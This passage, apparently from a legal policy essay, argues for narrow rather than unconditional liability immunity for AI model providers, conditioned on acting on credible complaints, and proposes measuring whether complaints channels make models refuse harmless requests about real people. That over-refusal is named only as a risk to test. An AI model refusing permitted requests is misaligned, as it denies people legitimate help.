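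A narrow protection for providers makes sense, but the case for unconditional immunity is weak. A provider should not be liable for text that a user dictated, or for a new trick that reasonable testing missed, as long as it accepts reports from deployers and outsiders and acts on credible ones. The protection should not cover actions such as issuing refunds or resetting passwords. In the EU, it could not override the Product Liability Directive, which does not cover damage to reputation anyway.

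How well this would work depends on whether complaints would lead providers to make their models refuse too much. Providers could test this by measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests about real people before and after they open a complaints channel. If refusals rose sharply, *Zeran*'s reasoning would apply to AI too, and the case for broader immunity would be stronger.
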